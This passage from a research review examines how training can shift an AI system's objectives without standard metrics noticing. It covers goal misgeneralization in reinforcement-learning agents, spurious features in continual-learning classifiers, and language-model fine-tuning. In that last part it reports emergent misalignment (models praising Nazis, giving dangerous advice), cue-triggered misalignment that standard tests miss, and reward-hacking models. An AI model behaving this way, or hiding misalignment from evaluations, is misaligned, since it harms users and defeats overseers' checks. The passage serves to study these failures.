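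An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often than that, so they were not ignoring the coin completely. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and tested their agents with an invisible coin. The average reward hardly changed, so those agents probably picked up nearly all their coins by accident.

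Two further tests helped identify the goals such agents had learned. In the first, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, which fits the goal "move right" better than "reach the wall". Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies. In the second test, an agent trained in mazes to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 episodes.

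An agent that misses coins might just be bad at the game, so both groups needed a rule for when to attribute a goal. Langosco and colleagues require goal-directed behaviour and low reward in the new environment, though *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define how low. Shah and colleagues chose examples that meet three criteria: the model behaves well in training but badly in the new setting, it visibly keeps its abilities there, and it performs some non-trivial task there almost as well as possible. They treat that task as the model's goal. Their formal definition adds that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform well.

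Shah and colleagues give the example of a grid with apples, shields and monsters. The agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, but if it holds a shield, the collision destroys the shield and the monster instead. Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In tests of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen the grid without monsters and did not do this. The short-episode agents still collected some apples, so their behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". An objective can likewise change by degree, so that the agent prefers one thing to another more or less strongly than before.

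The number of distinguishing situations needed in training to prevent such errors varies widely. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on prompts containing a cue that usually accompanied questions needing a search tool. When the cue accompanied the tool in at least 80 percent of cases, the models also began to search on maths problems that contained the cue. At 70 percent or below, this habit largely disappeared. Contradicting the cue in a fifth of the examples was therefore not enough, whereas placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels helped greatly in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that search for levels on which the agent falls far short of the best possible return. Their agents earned high returns under every training method on levels that did not distinguish the goals, even when they pursued the proxy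 on other levels.

An agent's objective can also change within a single run, and the change is visible in the score if the agent is often in situations where the old and new objectives lead to different behavior. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to find cheese that lay in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first drifted up and left, then headed consistently for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible one, fell sharply at each transition. The objective drifted in the direction the designers wanted, and the drift was visible because an agent that seeks the corner misses the cheese in many of the training episodes.

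All these agents learned one task in one round of training. The experiments show that an agent can score highly while pursuing an unintended goal, but they don't compare an agent's goals before and after it learns a second task.

### Mazes with two objects

Brown and Young made that comparison in small mazes. Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid with random walls, which the agent saw as an image. In the basic version, a training maze held one goal object, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 point for reaching it, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. With three colours and four shapes, there were 12 possible goals.

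Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of eight second goals. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents, from experiments that added distractors (objects that earned no reward), brought the total to 298.

The tests put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither. Such a test is a probe because different candidate goals lead to different choices. A new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Agents trained without distractors had never faced two objects at once, so they might well have chosen erratically.

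To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score v for each agent. The wider the gap between two scores, the more often the agent should reach the higher-scoring object first:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B)))

No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing. The agents' choices were therefore consistent enough that we can meaningfully ask how a second stage of training changes them.

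Each two-stage agent began as a copy of a single-stage one, so testing both compares two checkpoints over the same range of situations. The first goal still affected what agents pursued after they had trained on a second. For example, an agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross sought crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. This pattern held across the agents trained without distractors. Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in whether a particular colour or shape had appeared in the first goal, and the feature scored much higher at the end if it had.

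Old preferences could also stop new ones from forming. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it came to value crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training mattered when two goals shared a feature. For example, agents often valued a cross shape much less if it came in the second goal than if it came in the first. When the goals had nothing in common, order made little difference.

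The training rewards suggest why. In many runs, reward dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered. In other runs, reward did not drop because the new goal had a feature that the agent already sought. This would count as successful forward transfer, but the agent did well because of its old preference, which left little pressure to learn about the new shape.

### A model of how preferences change

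Brown and Young also built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model replaces the real network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A fixed table S, the same for all agents, converts w into a value for each feature. An object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value, or v = φ·Sw, where φ is a list that marks the object's two features.

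When the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

With two objects, the probability of reaching A is e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model then simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is one half, so it keeps p from reaching 1. The slope of J with respect to v is (1 − τv)p(1−p), which is zero when v = 1/τ. Training therefore raises the goal's value to 1/τ and stops. A second stage starts from the final w of the first.

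Without distractors, this process has a simple geometric description. Every step moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ. The settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a flat surface, and training moves w to that surface by the shortest path, a projection:

w(new) = w(old) + [(1/τ − v(old)) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

Training on several goals in turn is a series of such projections, each onto a different surface.

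A simplified version shows how this produces the effects in the mazes. Suppose S leaves w unchanged, all values start at zero, and 1/τ is 2. Each stage then raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until they add up to 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
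| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because training on a red cross doesn't affect them. In the third row, red already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins. The red cross needs only one more point, and half of that goes to red, so cross ends at 0.5 instead of 1. Reversing the order swaps the values of diamond and cross.

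The full model has 57 adjustable parameters (the 55 entries in S, plus τ and a starting value), which Brown and Young fitted to all 298 agents together. They measured its error by KL divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed frequencies match. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a model that gives every outcome equal probability. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so earlier stages matter. A version that used all the stages but left out their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. The order of the stages therefore has an effect, but it accounts for little of the variation.

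The published parameters can also be used to estimate what a standard metric would detect. The estimates here are for the agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, and assume that each stage runs until the values settle. The model predicts that the chance of reaching a blue diamond when it is the only object in the maze falls from 81 to 76 percent during the second stage. In mazes with both objects, it predicts that the share of choices that go to the blue diamond falls from 96 to 43 percent. These figures are calculated, not measured success rates. An accuracy table would show the first change as mild forgetting and would not show the second.

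The second stage was supposed to teach the agent to seek red crosses, but neither stage rewarded it for choosing one object over the other. Whether the new preference is a fault depends on what the designers wanted the agent to do in mazes with both objects.

### Scores near the ceiling

If the agent's success rate starts out higher, even less of the change shows. To illustrate this with invented values and the model's formula for p, suppose an object's value falls from 6 before an update to 4 after it, while a rival object's value stays at 5.

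| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the object alone | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Preference for it over the rival | 73% | 27% |

The agent now usually chooses the other object, but its score on the old task has fallen by only 1.6 points. Success on the old task depends on how the object's value, v, compares with the value of reaching nothing, and when v is 4 the agent still almost always chooses the object. The success rate, p, also changes little with v when it is near its ceiling. A small change in v changes p by about p(1−p) times as much, and that factor is 0.25 when p is 50 percent but only 0.018 when p is 98.2 percent.

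Suppose a researcher runs 100 episodes of each test on both checkpoints. The drop in success has a standard error of about 1.4 points, almost as large as the drop, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Preference drops by 46 points, with a standard error of about 6. If instead the object had stayed at 6 and the rival had risen from 5 to 7, the preference would have reversed in the same way, but the old score would not have changed.

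The old tests include none of the formal bound's distinguishing situations, because the old mazes never contain a rival. The small drop comes from a slightly weaker pull towards the object.

The illustration assumes that the same values govern both an agent's success with one object and its choice between two. Brown and Young's scores predict choices between pairs well, which supports the second half of this assumption. But they fitted the scores only to mazes with two objects, so the link to success with one object is untested. A real agent might lose its preference for an object and still reach it every time when it is the only one in the maze, and the old score would then reveal even less of the change.

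### What nobody has measured

Brown and Young's agents all used the same type of image-processing network and the same learning algorithm, and they trained on one kind of maze in at most two stages. Each agent trained from only one random seed. This matters less for the general patterns, which are averages over many combinations of goals, but a single case, such as the agent that went from blue diamonds to red crosses, might have turned out differently with another seed. Some of the details probably won't carry over to other agents. In these mazes shape usually influenced preferences more than colour, whereas the maze agent of Langosco and colleagues chose the yellow gem, which matched its old goal in colour but not in shape.

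Brown and Young do not report how often two-stage agents still reached their first goal when it was alone in the maze, which is R(2,1) in the accuracy matrix. This is the main gap in their evidence on whether standard metrics miss objective drift. They give training curves for some agents and preference tests for all of them. Their results therefore show that a second stage of training changes preferences, but not that scores on the first goal stayed high.

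Studies of continual learning in robots measure success rates, which don't show which goal a robot would pursue if two were available. In *Simple Recipe Works*, robot-control models learned tasks one after another with no special protection against forgetting. Success on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 and 1.0 points on two benchmarks and rose by 2.4 points on a third. Success on tasks outside the training sequence also rose, by 3.3 to 5.8 points. The three main metrics in *Dream to Remember* (2026), a more recent robot study, are also all calculated from a table of success rates. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, warns that total return alone can hide how competing objectives shaped an agent's decisions.

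No known study reports both a full accuracy matrix and preference tests for the same agents. The missing scores for the maze agents would be easy to collect, since Brown and Young have released their code and data. Running each of the 96 two-stage agents for 100 episodes with only the first goal in the maze would take 9,600 episodes in total, fewer than the 27,600 that each agent played in the preference tests.

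## Experiments on image classifiers that give right answers for the wrong reasons

An image classifier labels pictures without planning or making trade-offs, so it has no goal in the full sense. But it can score well by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, much as an agent can collect coins by running to the wall. Researchers call such a feature spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. They can add one to the training images, leave it out of some test images and measure the change in accuracy. This makes it easy to collect two measurements that are missing as a pair for the maze agents: scores on the old tasks, and answers in cases where competing rules give different answers.

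### Near-perfect scores on the old tasks

Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, trained classifiers on computer-generated pictures of four objects each. In all three tasks, a picture is positive if it contains both a sphere and a small cube. Each task also has a giveaway that appears in all of that task's positive pictures and none of its negative ones: a blue object in the first task, a metal object in the second and a large object in the third.

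In the "disjoint" version of the dataset, a giveaway appears only in its own task. In the "strict" version, it can also appear in both positive and negative pictures from the other tasks. Another test set contains unbiased pictures, in which only the sphere and the cube determine the label. Half of these are positive, so guessing scores 50 percent. The table gives the final accuracies of a standard image network in percent.

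| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Unbiased pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint, replay of 100 stored pictures | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 50.1 |
| Disjoint, all earlier pictures kept | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 49.9 |
| Strict, no protection against forgetting | 49.1 | 48.9 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Strict, all earlier pictures kept | 85.9 | 91.0 | 88.8 | 72.6 |
| Strict, all tasks at once | 98.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 95.7 |

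In the first row, average accuracy is 99.9 percent. Backward transfer is zero, because the network also scored 100.0 and 99.6 on the first two tasks just after learning them. Yet it does no better than guessing on unbiased pictures. The same kind of network can learn the correct rule, since it reaches 97 percent when it trains on unbiased pictures.

Busch and colleagues suggest that the network learned to answer yes to any picture with a blue, metal or large object. More than 99 percent of random four-object scenes contain at least one such object, so a network following this rule would answer yes to almost every unbiased picture and be right half the time.

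If they are correct, the network's rule probably changed during training without affecting its scores on earlier tasks. The rule "blue" is enough for the first task, and "blue, metal or large" works for all three. The first task's test pictures contain no metal or large objects, so both rules give the same answers on them. The experiment doesn't confirm this change step by step, because the main results give one unbiased score per method rather than one per checkpoint.

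The combined rule fails in the strict version, where a blue object can appear in a negative picture of the second task. A network that trains on all three tasks at once learns something close to the correct rule. But a network that trains on the tasks in order scores 23 points lower on unbiased pictures, even if it keeps every earlier picture. By the third task both networks have the same data, but they differ in what they had learned before that task began. Early preferences also held back later ones in the maze agents.

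### Features that work only within one task

Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, calls such cues local spurious features, because they predict the label within a task but not across the whole sequence. If one task contains only red cars and white bikes, colour separates the two classes perfectly, but it stops doing so when a later task includes a white car.

These features can occur in a dataset without anyone planting them. Lesort split ordinary image datasets into five tasks with different classes and trained a separate output layer for each task on top of a fixed, pretrained network. Each output layer was frozen after its task, so forgetting was impossible. The classifiers did well at choosing among the classes of one task, but accuracy fell considerably when the same weights were used to choose among the classes of all five.

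Choosing among more classes is harder anyway, so Lesort ran a control with a classifier that picks the class whose average features are nearest to the image's. This classifier does not select features, and its accuracy fell much less. Much of the original drop therefore came from features that separated the classes within a task but not across tasks. A researcher who saw only the drop might have mistaken it for forgetting, although no weights had changed.

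Lesort also planted spurious features by adding a small coloured square to photographs of vehicles and animals, with one colour for each class and new colours in each of ten tasks. After one task, a model was almost perfect on test images with squares and close to chance on images without them. When every training image had a square, the continual learners averaged below 70 percent on clean images, compared with 97 percent for a model trained on clean images. Lesort warns that some protections against forgetting can make this worse, because a method that protects the weights that mattered most for an old task may protect the ones that detect the square.

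These experiments leave open whether a later task can change which features a network uses on an earlier one. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, tested this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they split into ten tasks. In a strongly biased task, half of the classes appear almost always in colour and the other half almost always in grey. The test set has both versions of every image. Their measure of bias takes the images that the network labels correctly and counts how many it gets wrong when only the colour changes:

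bias = (correct answers that become wrong after the switch) / (all correct answers)

In one experiment, the first nine tasks were unbiased and the tenth was either unbiased or strongly biased. Networks that ended on the biased task showed more colour bias on the first task's images than the other networks did, but their accuracy on that task was roughly the same. The difference in bias was largest under training settings that let the network adapt freely to new tasks.

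An invented example shows how accuracy can hide such a difference. Suppose two networks each label 100 images in both versions, giving 200 answers each. The first network gets both versions of 60 images right and both versions of the other 40 wrong. The second gets both versions right for 30 images, only one version right for 60, and neither for 10. Both networks give 120 correct answers, an accuracy of 60 percent. But the first network's bias is 0, and the second's is 60/120, or 50 percent. The old test set in this example contains cases that distinguish the networks, but averaging over all the answers loses that information.

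Of these classifier studies, the comparison by Lee and colleagues comes closest to showing objective drift. The evidence is still indirect, because they compared networks from separate training runs rather than two checkpoints of one network.

They also tried to repair the network by retraining its output layer on a stored sample with equal numbers from each group. When the task was to judge whether faces were young, retraining with 640 stored images reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 37.5 to 30.5 percentage points. Average accuracy fell from 81.0 to 80.0 percent, so anyone choosing by average accuracy alone would have kept the more biased network.

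### Learning a new task for the wrong reasons

Spurious patterns can also inflate scores that measure how well a network learns something new. Studies of networks that learn from a continuous stream often report online accuracy, which is accuracy on the next few images to arrive. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, found that labels in such streams tend to repeat from one image to the next. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, a classifier that ignored the images and repeated the last label was right 50 percent of the time.

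They then designed a network to overfit to recent images. It reached 82 percent online accuracy but only 5 percent on a test of everything the stream had covered. When they scored it on images 256 places further along, where runs of the same label no longer helped, its accuracy fell by about 70 points. The test of old material did expose the problem in this case, because repeating the latest label gets almost no answers right on that test.

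Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, propose a more general check, the Einstellung Rigidity Index. The name comes from the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which a familiar method keeps people from finding a better one. The index compares a continual learner with a network that trains from scratch on the new task alone, using images that carry a suspected shortcut. It has three parts:

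- Adaptation delay is the number of passes through the new data that the continual learner needs to reach a set accuracy, minus the number that the scratch network needs.
- Performance deficit is the scratch network's final accuracy minus the continual learner's.
- Relative suboptimal feature reliance is Δ(continual) − Δ(scratch), where Δ is accuracy with the shortcut visible minus accuracy with it masked.

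The warning pattern is a continual learner that learns much faster, ends at least as accurate and loses more accuracy when the shortcut disappears.

Gu and Shi trained networks on eight broad categories from CIFAR-100 and then on four new ones. Every image in two of the new categories had a 4-by-4-pixel magenta patch in the top-left corner. In the masking test, they covered the patch with a black square. The table shows their results for the two patched categories.

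| Training | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch masked | Performance deficit | Relative reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.628 | 0.608 | | |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.600 | 0.695 | 0.028 | −0.115 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.606 | 0.691 | 0.022 | −0.105 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.601 | 0.676 | 0.027 | −0.095 |
| Gradient projection memory | 0.602 | 0.694 | 0.026 | −0.112 |
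| Deep generative replay | 0.381 | 0.502 | 0.247 | −0.141 |

The deficit is positive for all five continual learners, although for elastic weight consolidation and gradient projection memory it is no larger than the spread between runs. Gu and Shi describe the deficit as mostly negative in one passage discussing these results, but the accuracies in the table contradict that.

Masking the patch raised every continual learner's accuracy, by 7.5 to 12.1 points, so the patch was a distractor for them rather than a shortcut. The experiment therefore did not produce the warning pattern. This may be partly because both patched categories had the same patch, which could help a network tell them from the other categories but not from each other.

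The index concerns how a network learns a new task, so it would not reveal a change in how the network handles old ones. The masking test could reveal such a change if researchers ran it on old images before and after an update, but they would first have to know which feature to mask.

### Low scores when knowledge remains

Accuracy can also understate what a network has retained. It can collapse on an old task while the network still contains most of what it needs for that task. Researchers check for this with a linear probe, which means they keep the network fixed and train a new linear classifier on its internal activations, using data from the old task. If the probe does well, the activations still separate the old classes.

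Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, define representation forgetting as the drop in probe accuracy after training on new tasks. They point out that shuffling the order of the features entering an output layer would ruin its accuracy without destroying any information. In their ten-task version of CIFAR-100, plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the first task from 82.2 to 20.8 percent, but a probe reached 64.8 percent. A method that replayed 20 stored images per class beat fine-tuning by 40 points on ordinary accuracy but by only 11 points on probe accuracy.

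Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, report a more extreme case. First-task accuracy fell from 0.548 to 0.000 over ten tasks, while probe accuracy fell only from 0.616 to 0.468. Adding a new output layer to the frozen network brought accuracy back to 0.415. They conclude that forgetting is mainly a loss of access to knowledge rather than its destruction.

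Other methods give similar results. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, split activations into simpler recurring patterns and found that a linear correction restored many patterns that had seemed lost, though recovery weakened as more tasks followed. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) covers machine unlearning, in which developers deliberately remove a class from a network. Four unlearning methods cut accuracy on the class to zero or almost zero, but probes still recovered it with 70 to 83 percent accuracy.

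However, a successful probe does not prove that the network remembers the old task. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) compares pairs of networks trained on the same sequence of tasks, except that one network in each pair skipped a task. Just after that task, the network that had trained on it scored 12 to 23 points higher on the probe. By the end of the 19-task sequence, the lead was at most 2.3 points. Most of the final probe score could therefore have come from training on the other tasks.

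Hess and colleagues also propose measuring forgetting against what the network gained from the task:

relative forgetting = (score just after the task − later score) / (score just after − score just before)

If probe accuracy is 70 percent before a task, 86 percent just after it and 72 percent later, the drop is only 14 points, but that is 88 percent of the 16 points gained. By this measure, forgetting was about as severe in the internal features as in the outputs, except on the first few tasks.

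Trivedi and Melwani acknowledge van de Ven's caution and offer the new output layer as further evidence. But a linear probe is also a linear layer trained on a fixed network, so the same objection applies. Their results also suggest that later tasks contributed. In the network's first block of layers, probe accuracy on the first task rose from 0.645 to 0.667 during later training, which memory alone cannot explain.

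### Why a feature is not yet a goal

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. For example, an agent that runs to the wall rather than the coin may still encode the coin's exact position.

The masking and colour-switch tests show which features affect a network's answers, but those features can change without the network's goal changing. Suppose an agent recognizes coins by their yellow colour, and an update makes it rely on their round shape instead. It will now ignore yellow gems that it used to collect. Perhaps it used to seek yellow things, or perhaps it always sought coins and mistook the gems for them. Its later actions could help settle this, for example if the old version turned away from a gem once it was close enough to see the shape. A classifier gives one answer per image and takes no later action, so researchers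 cannot separate the two explanations in the same way.

The equality proof treats a label as an action, so it applies to classifiers as well as agents. It explains the near-perfect scores of Busch and colleagues' network just as it explains the coin table. The experiments with planted patches and tinted photographs, however, provide no estimate of how often later training changes an agent's goal. In their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) call for more evaluation of shortcuts outside classification.

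## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

A language model can respond to questions on almost any topic, so researchers can fine-tune it on one topic and test it on others. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Most finished models have already learned to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. This earlier training is in effect an old task, and fine-tuning may change what the model learned from it.

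### Harmful answers outside the training topic

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment and described it again in *Nature* in 2026.

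Most later studies reuse their test, which consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. The model answers each question many times, and a second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100, once for agreement with human values and once for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on values and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold is a crude control for capability, because it excludes answers that make no sense.

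Models differ widely in how susceptible they are. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduces the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but finds it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Three others show it in one of two training runs.

### Prompts that resemble the training data

Real training data rarely consists entirely of harmful examples, so in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They asked the eight questions in two ways. The standard test used only the question. The other added a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. The instruction doesn't mention security or harm, but it makes the prompt look like the coding examples.

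On the standard questions, less than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned even when insecure code made up 90 percent of its training data. With the coding prompt, the rate was 25.0 percent, and it was 22.3 percent when a fifth of the data was insecure code. GPT-4.1 stayed below 2.1 percent on the standard questions but reached 43.3 percent with the coding prompt. A developer who compared GPT-4o before and after this training on the standard questions would have seen almost no change. None of those questions asks for an answer in code, so α in the earlier bound is close to zero.

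In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used a topic instead of a format as the cue. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were for safe dishes without fish. They then wrote a sea-themed version of each standard question.

| Standard question | Misaligned | Sea-themed version | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
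| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored | 0% | Feeling bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

The model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives true answers or plausible false ones. Models with ordinary emergent misalignment do worse on it, so a developer might have relied on it as a second check. The misalignment was less well hidden in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions even when only 10 percent of the recipes were poisonous.

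Betley and colleagues included a control in which users requested the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this control data passed the standard test. When Dubiński and colleagues added similar classroom wording to the questions, 7.1 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, though only 0.3 percent of GPT-4o's were.

The cue can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. During training, a system prompt told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Such a prompt is meant to account for the odd answers so that the model will not give them elsewhere. Seven of the ten trained models said they were Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers without the prompt, but the rate was close to 100 percent with it. Some of the models also claimed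 to be Hitler when the prompt told them *never* to adopt an unexpected character. A tester who didn't know the training data would be unlikely to try that prompt.

Even without a hidden cue, the eight questions can miss a change because they cover few kinds of behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, using about 3,200 test items. For each behaviour they calculated

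Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics also gave 0.00, with a Δ of 0.31 for deception. These shifts are smaller than they may look, because the models often gave deceptive answers before the training. If the rate before was 0.6, a Δ of 0.31 is a rise of about 12 percentage points.

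The standard questions measure the overall size of a change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between their results and the average shift across the eight behaviours. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues also tracked coherence and general ability, since a weaker model can give worse answers without any change in its values. The model with the largest shift, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly seven points of general ability, so lost skill may explain part of its shift. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

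### Benign training after harmful training

The experiments so far involve a single round of fine-tuning, but Dubiński and colleagues also tested two rounds in sequence. They first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, as a developer might do to repair the damage.

After repair with 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score was close to that of the original GPT-4o. With the coding prompt, however, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original model gave none. The repair therefore restored the model's score on the standard questions without fully restoring its earlier behaviour.

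The remaining effect is very small. Each of three training runs produced 100 answers to each of eight questions, or 2,400 in all, so the 0.41 percent rate is about ten misaligned answers, compared with about one without the coding prompt. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and with a different set of chat examples. But benign training had removed nearly all of the misalignment that these prompts could reveal. The mixed-data experiment is much stronger evidence that the standard test can miss a large change.

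More misalignment remained in models studied by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose work Dubiński and colleagues discuss. The models had learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned. After safety training on chat-like prompts, their misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on tests in which they acted as agents. The tests that seemed to confirm the safety training's success used the same kind of prompt as the training itself.

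### How far dataset artefacts explain the results

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier studies suggest. They collected 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe answer and a risky one, and trained the model Qwen2.5-14B on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. The first round produced emergent misalignment. In the second, about 40 safe examples removed most of it. The third round had little effect, as if the safe examples had made the model resistant to the risky ones.

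The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues gave both sets similar lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the third round misaligned the model again. The length difference therefore affects claims about how quickly a model recovers and how well it resists later harm, but it doesn't explain the misalignment in the first round, which they reproduced. They also failed to confirm an internal warning sign from earlier work, a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, because in their runs it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers.

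The form of the data can matter for the first round too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents with relevant harmful content did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from the same content did. The rates from one dataset may therefore not carry over to another, even when both contain the same harmful content.

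The 10,000 examples used in the two-stage experiment on GPT-4o are a poor guide to how much benign training a repair needs, because code and chat answers differ in length and format as well as in harmfulness, and those differences may have affected the speed of recovery. The contrast between prompts is less open to this objection, because both tests use the same checkpoint and therefore the same weights.

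The scoring adds a separate uncertainty. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that misalignment rates shift when a different judge scores the same answers or when researchers change the thresholds. A gap between 0.4 and 25 percent would probably remain after such changes, but a gap of nine answers in 2,400 might not.

### Drift during ordinary task training

Most fine-tuning data isn't harmful. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming and measured 15 aspects of their behaviour before and after. These included refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery of the user, willingness to accept correction, and preference for power.

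The experiments compared two main training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes its own solutions and is rewarded when a program confirms they are correct. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the 15 measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points in either direction, and reinforcement learning by 1.53 points. Of the 60 comparisons (15 measures on each of four models), an equivalence test with a 5-point margin classed 18 as shifted after supervised fine-tuning, but only 3 after reinforcement learning.

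After supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 comparisons improved and 30 got worse, with individual changes ranging from −26 to +18 points. A single alignment score averaged over all of them could therefore have changed little.

Elcock and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. On two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average shift from 4.68 to 2.29 points. The penalty undid improvements as well as harm because it pulls the model back towards its old behaviour.

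To see whether the models had also changed internally, they used pairs of texts that show opposite behaviours, such as flattering and honest replies. They recorded the model's activations for each text and measured the distance between the averages of the two groups. The result is a ratio:

separation = (distance after training) / (distance before training)

A ratio below 1 means the model's activations distinguish the two behaviours less clearly than before. Across checkpoints, changes in this ratio correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts tested. The absolute correlations ranged from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking.

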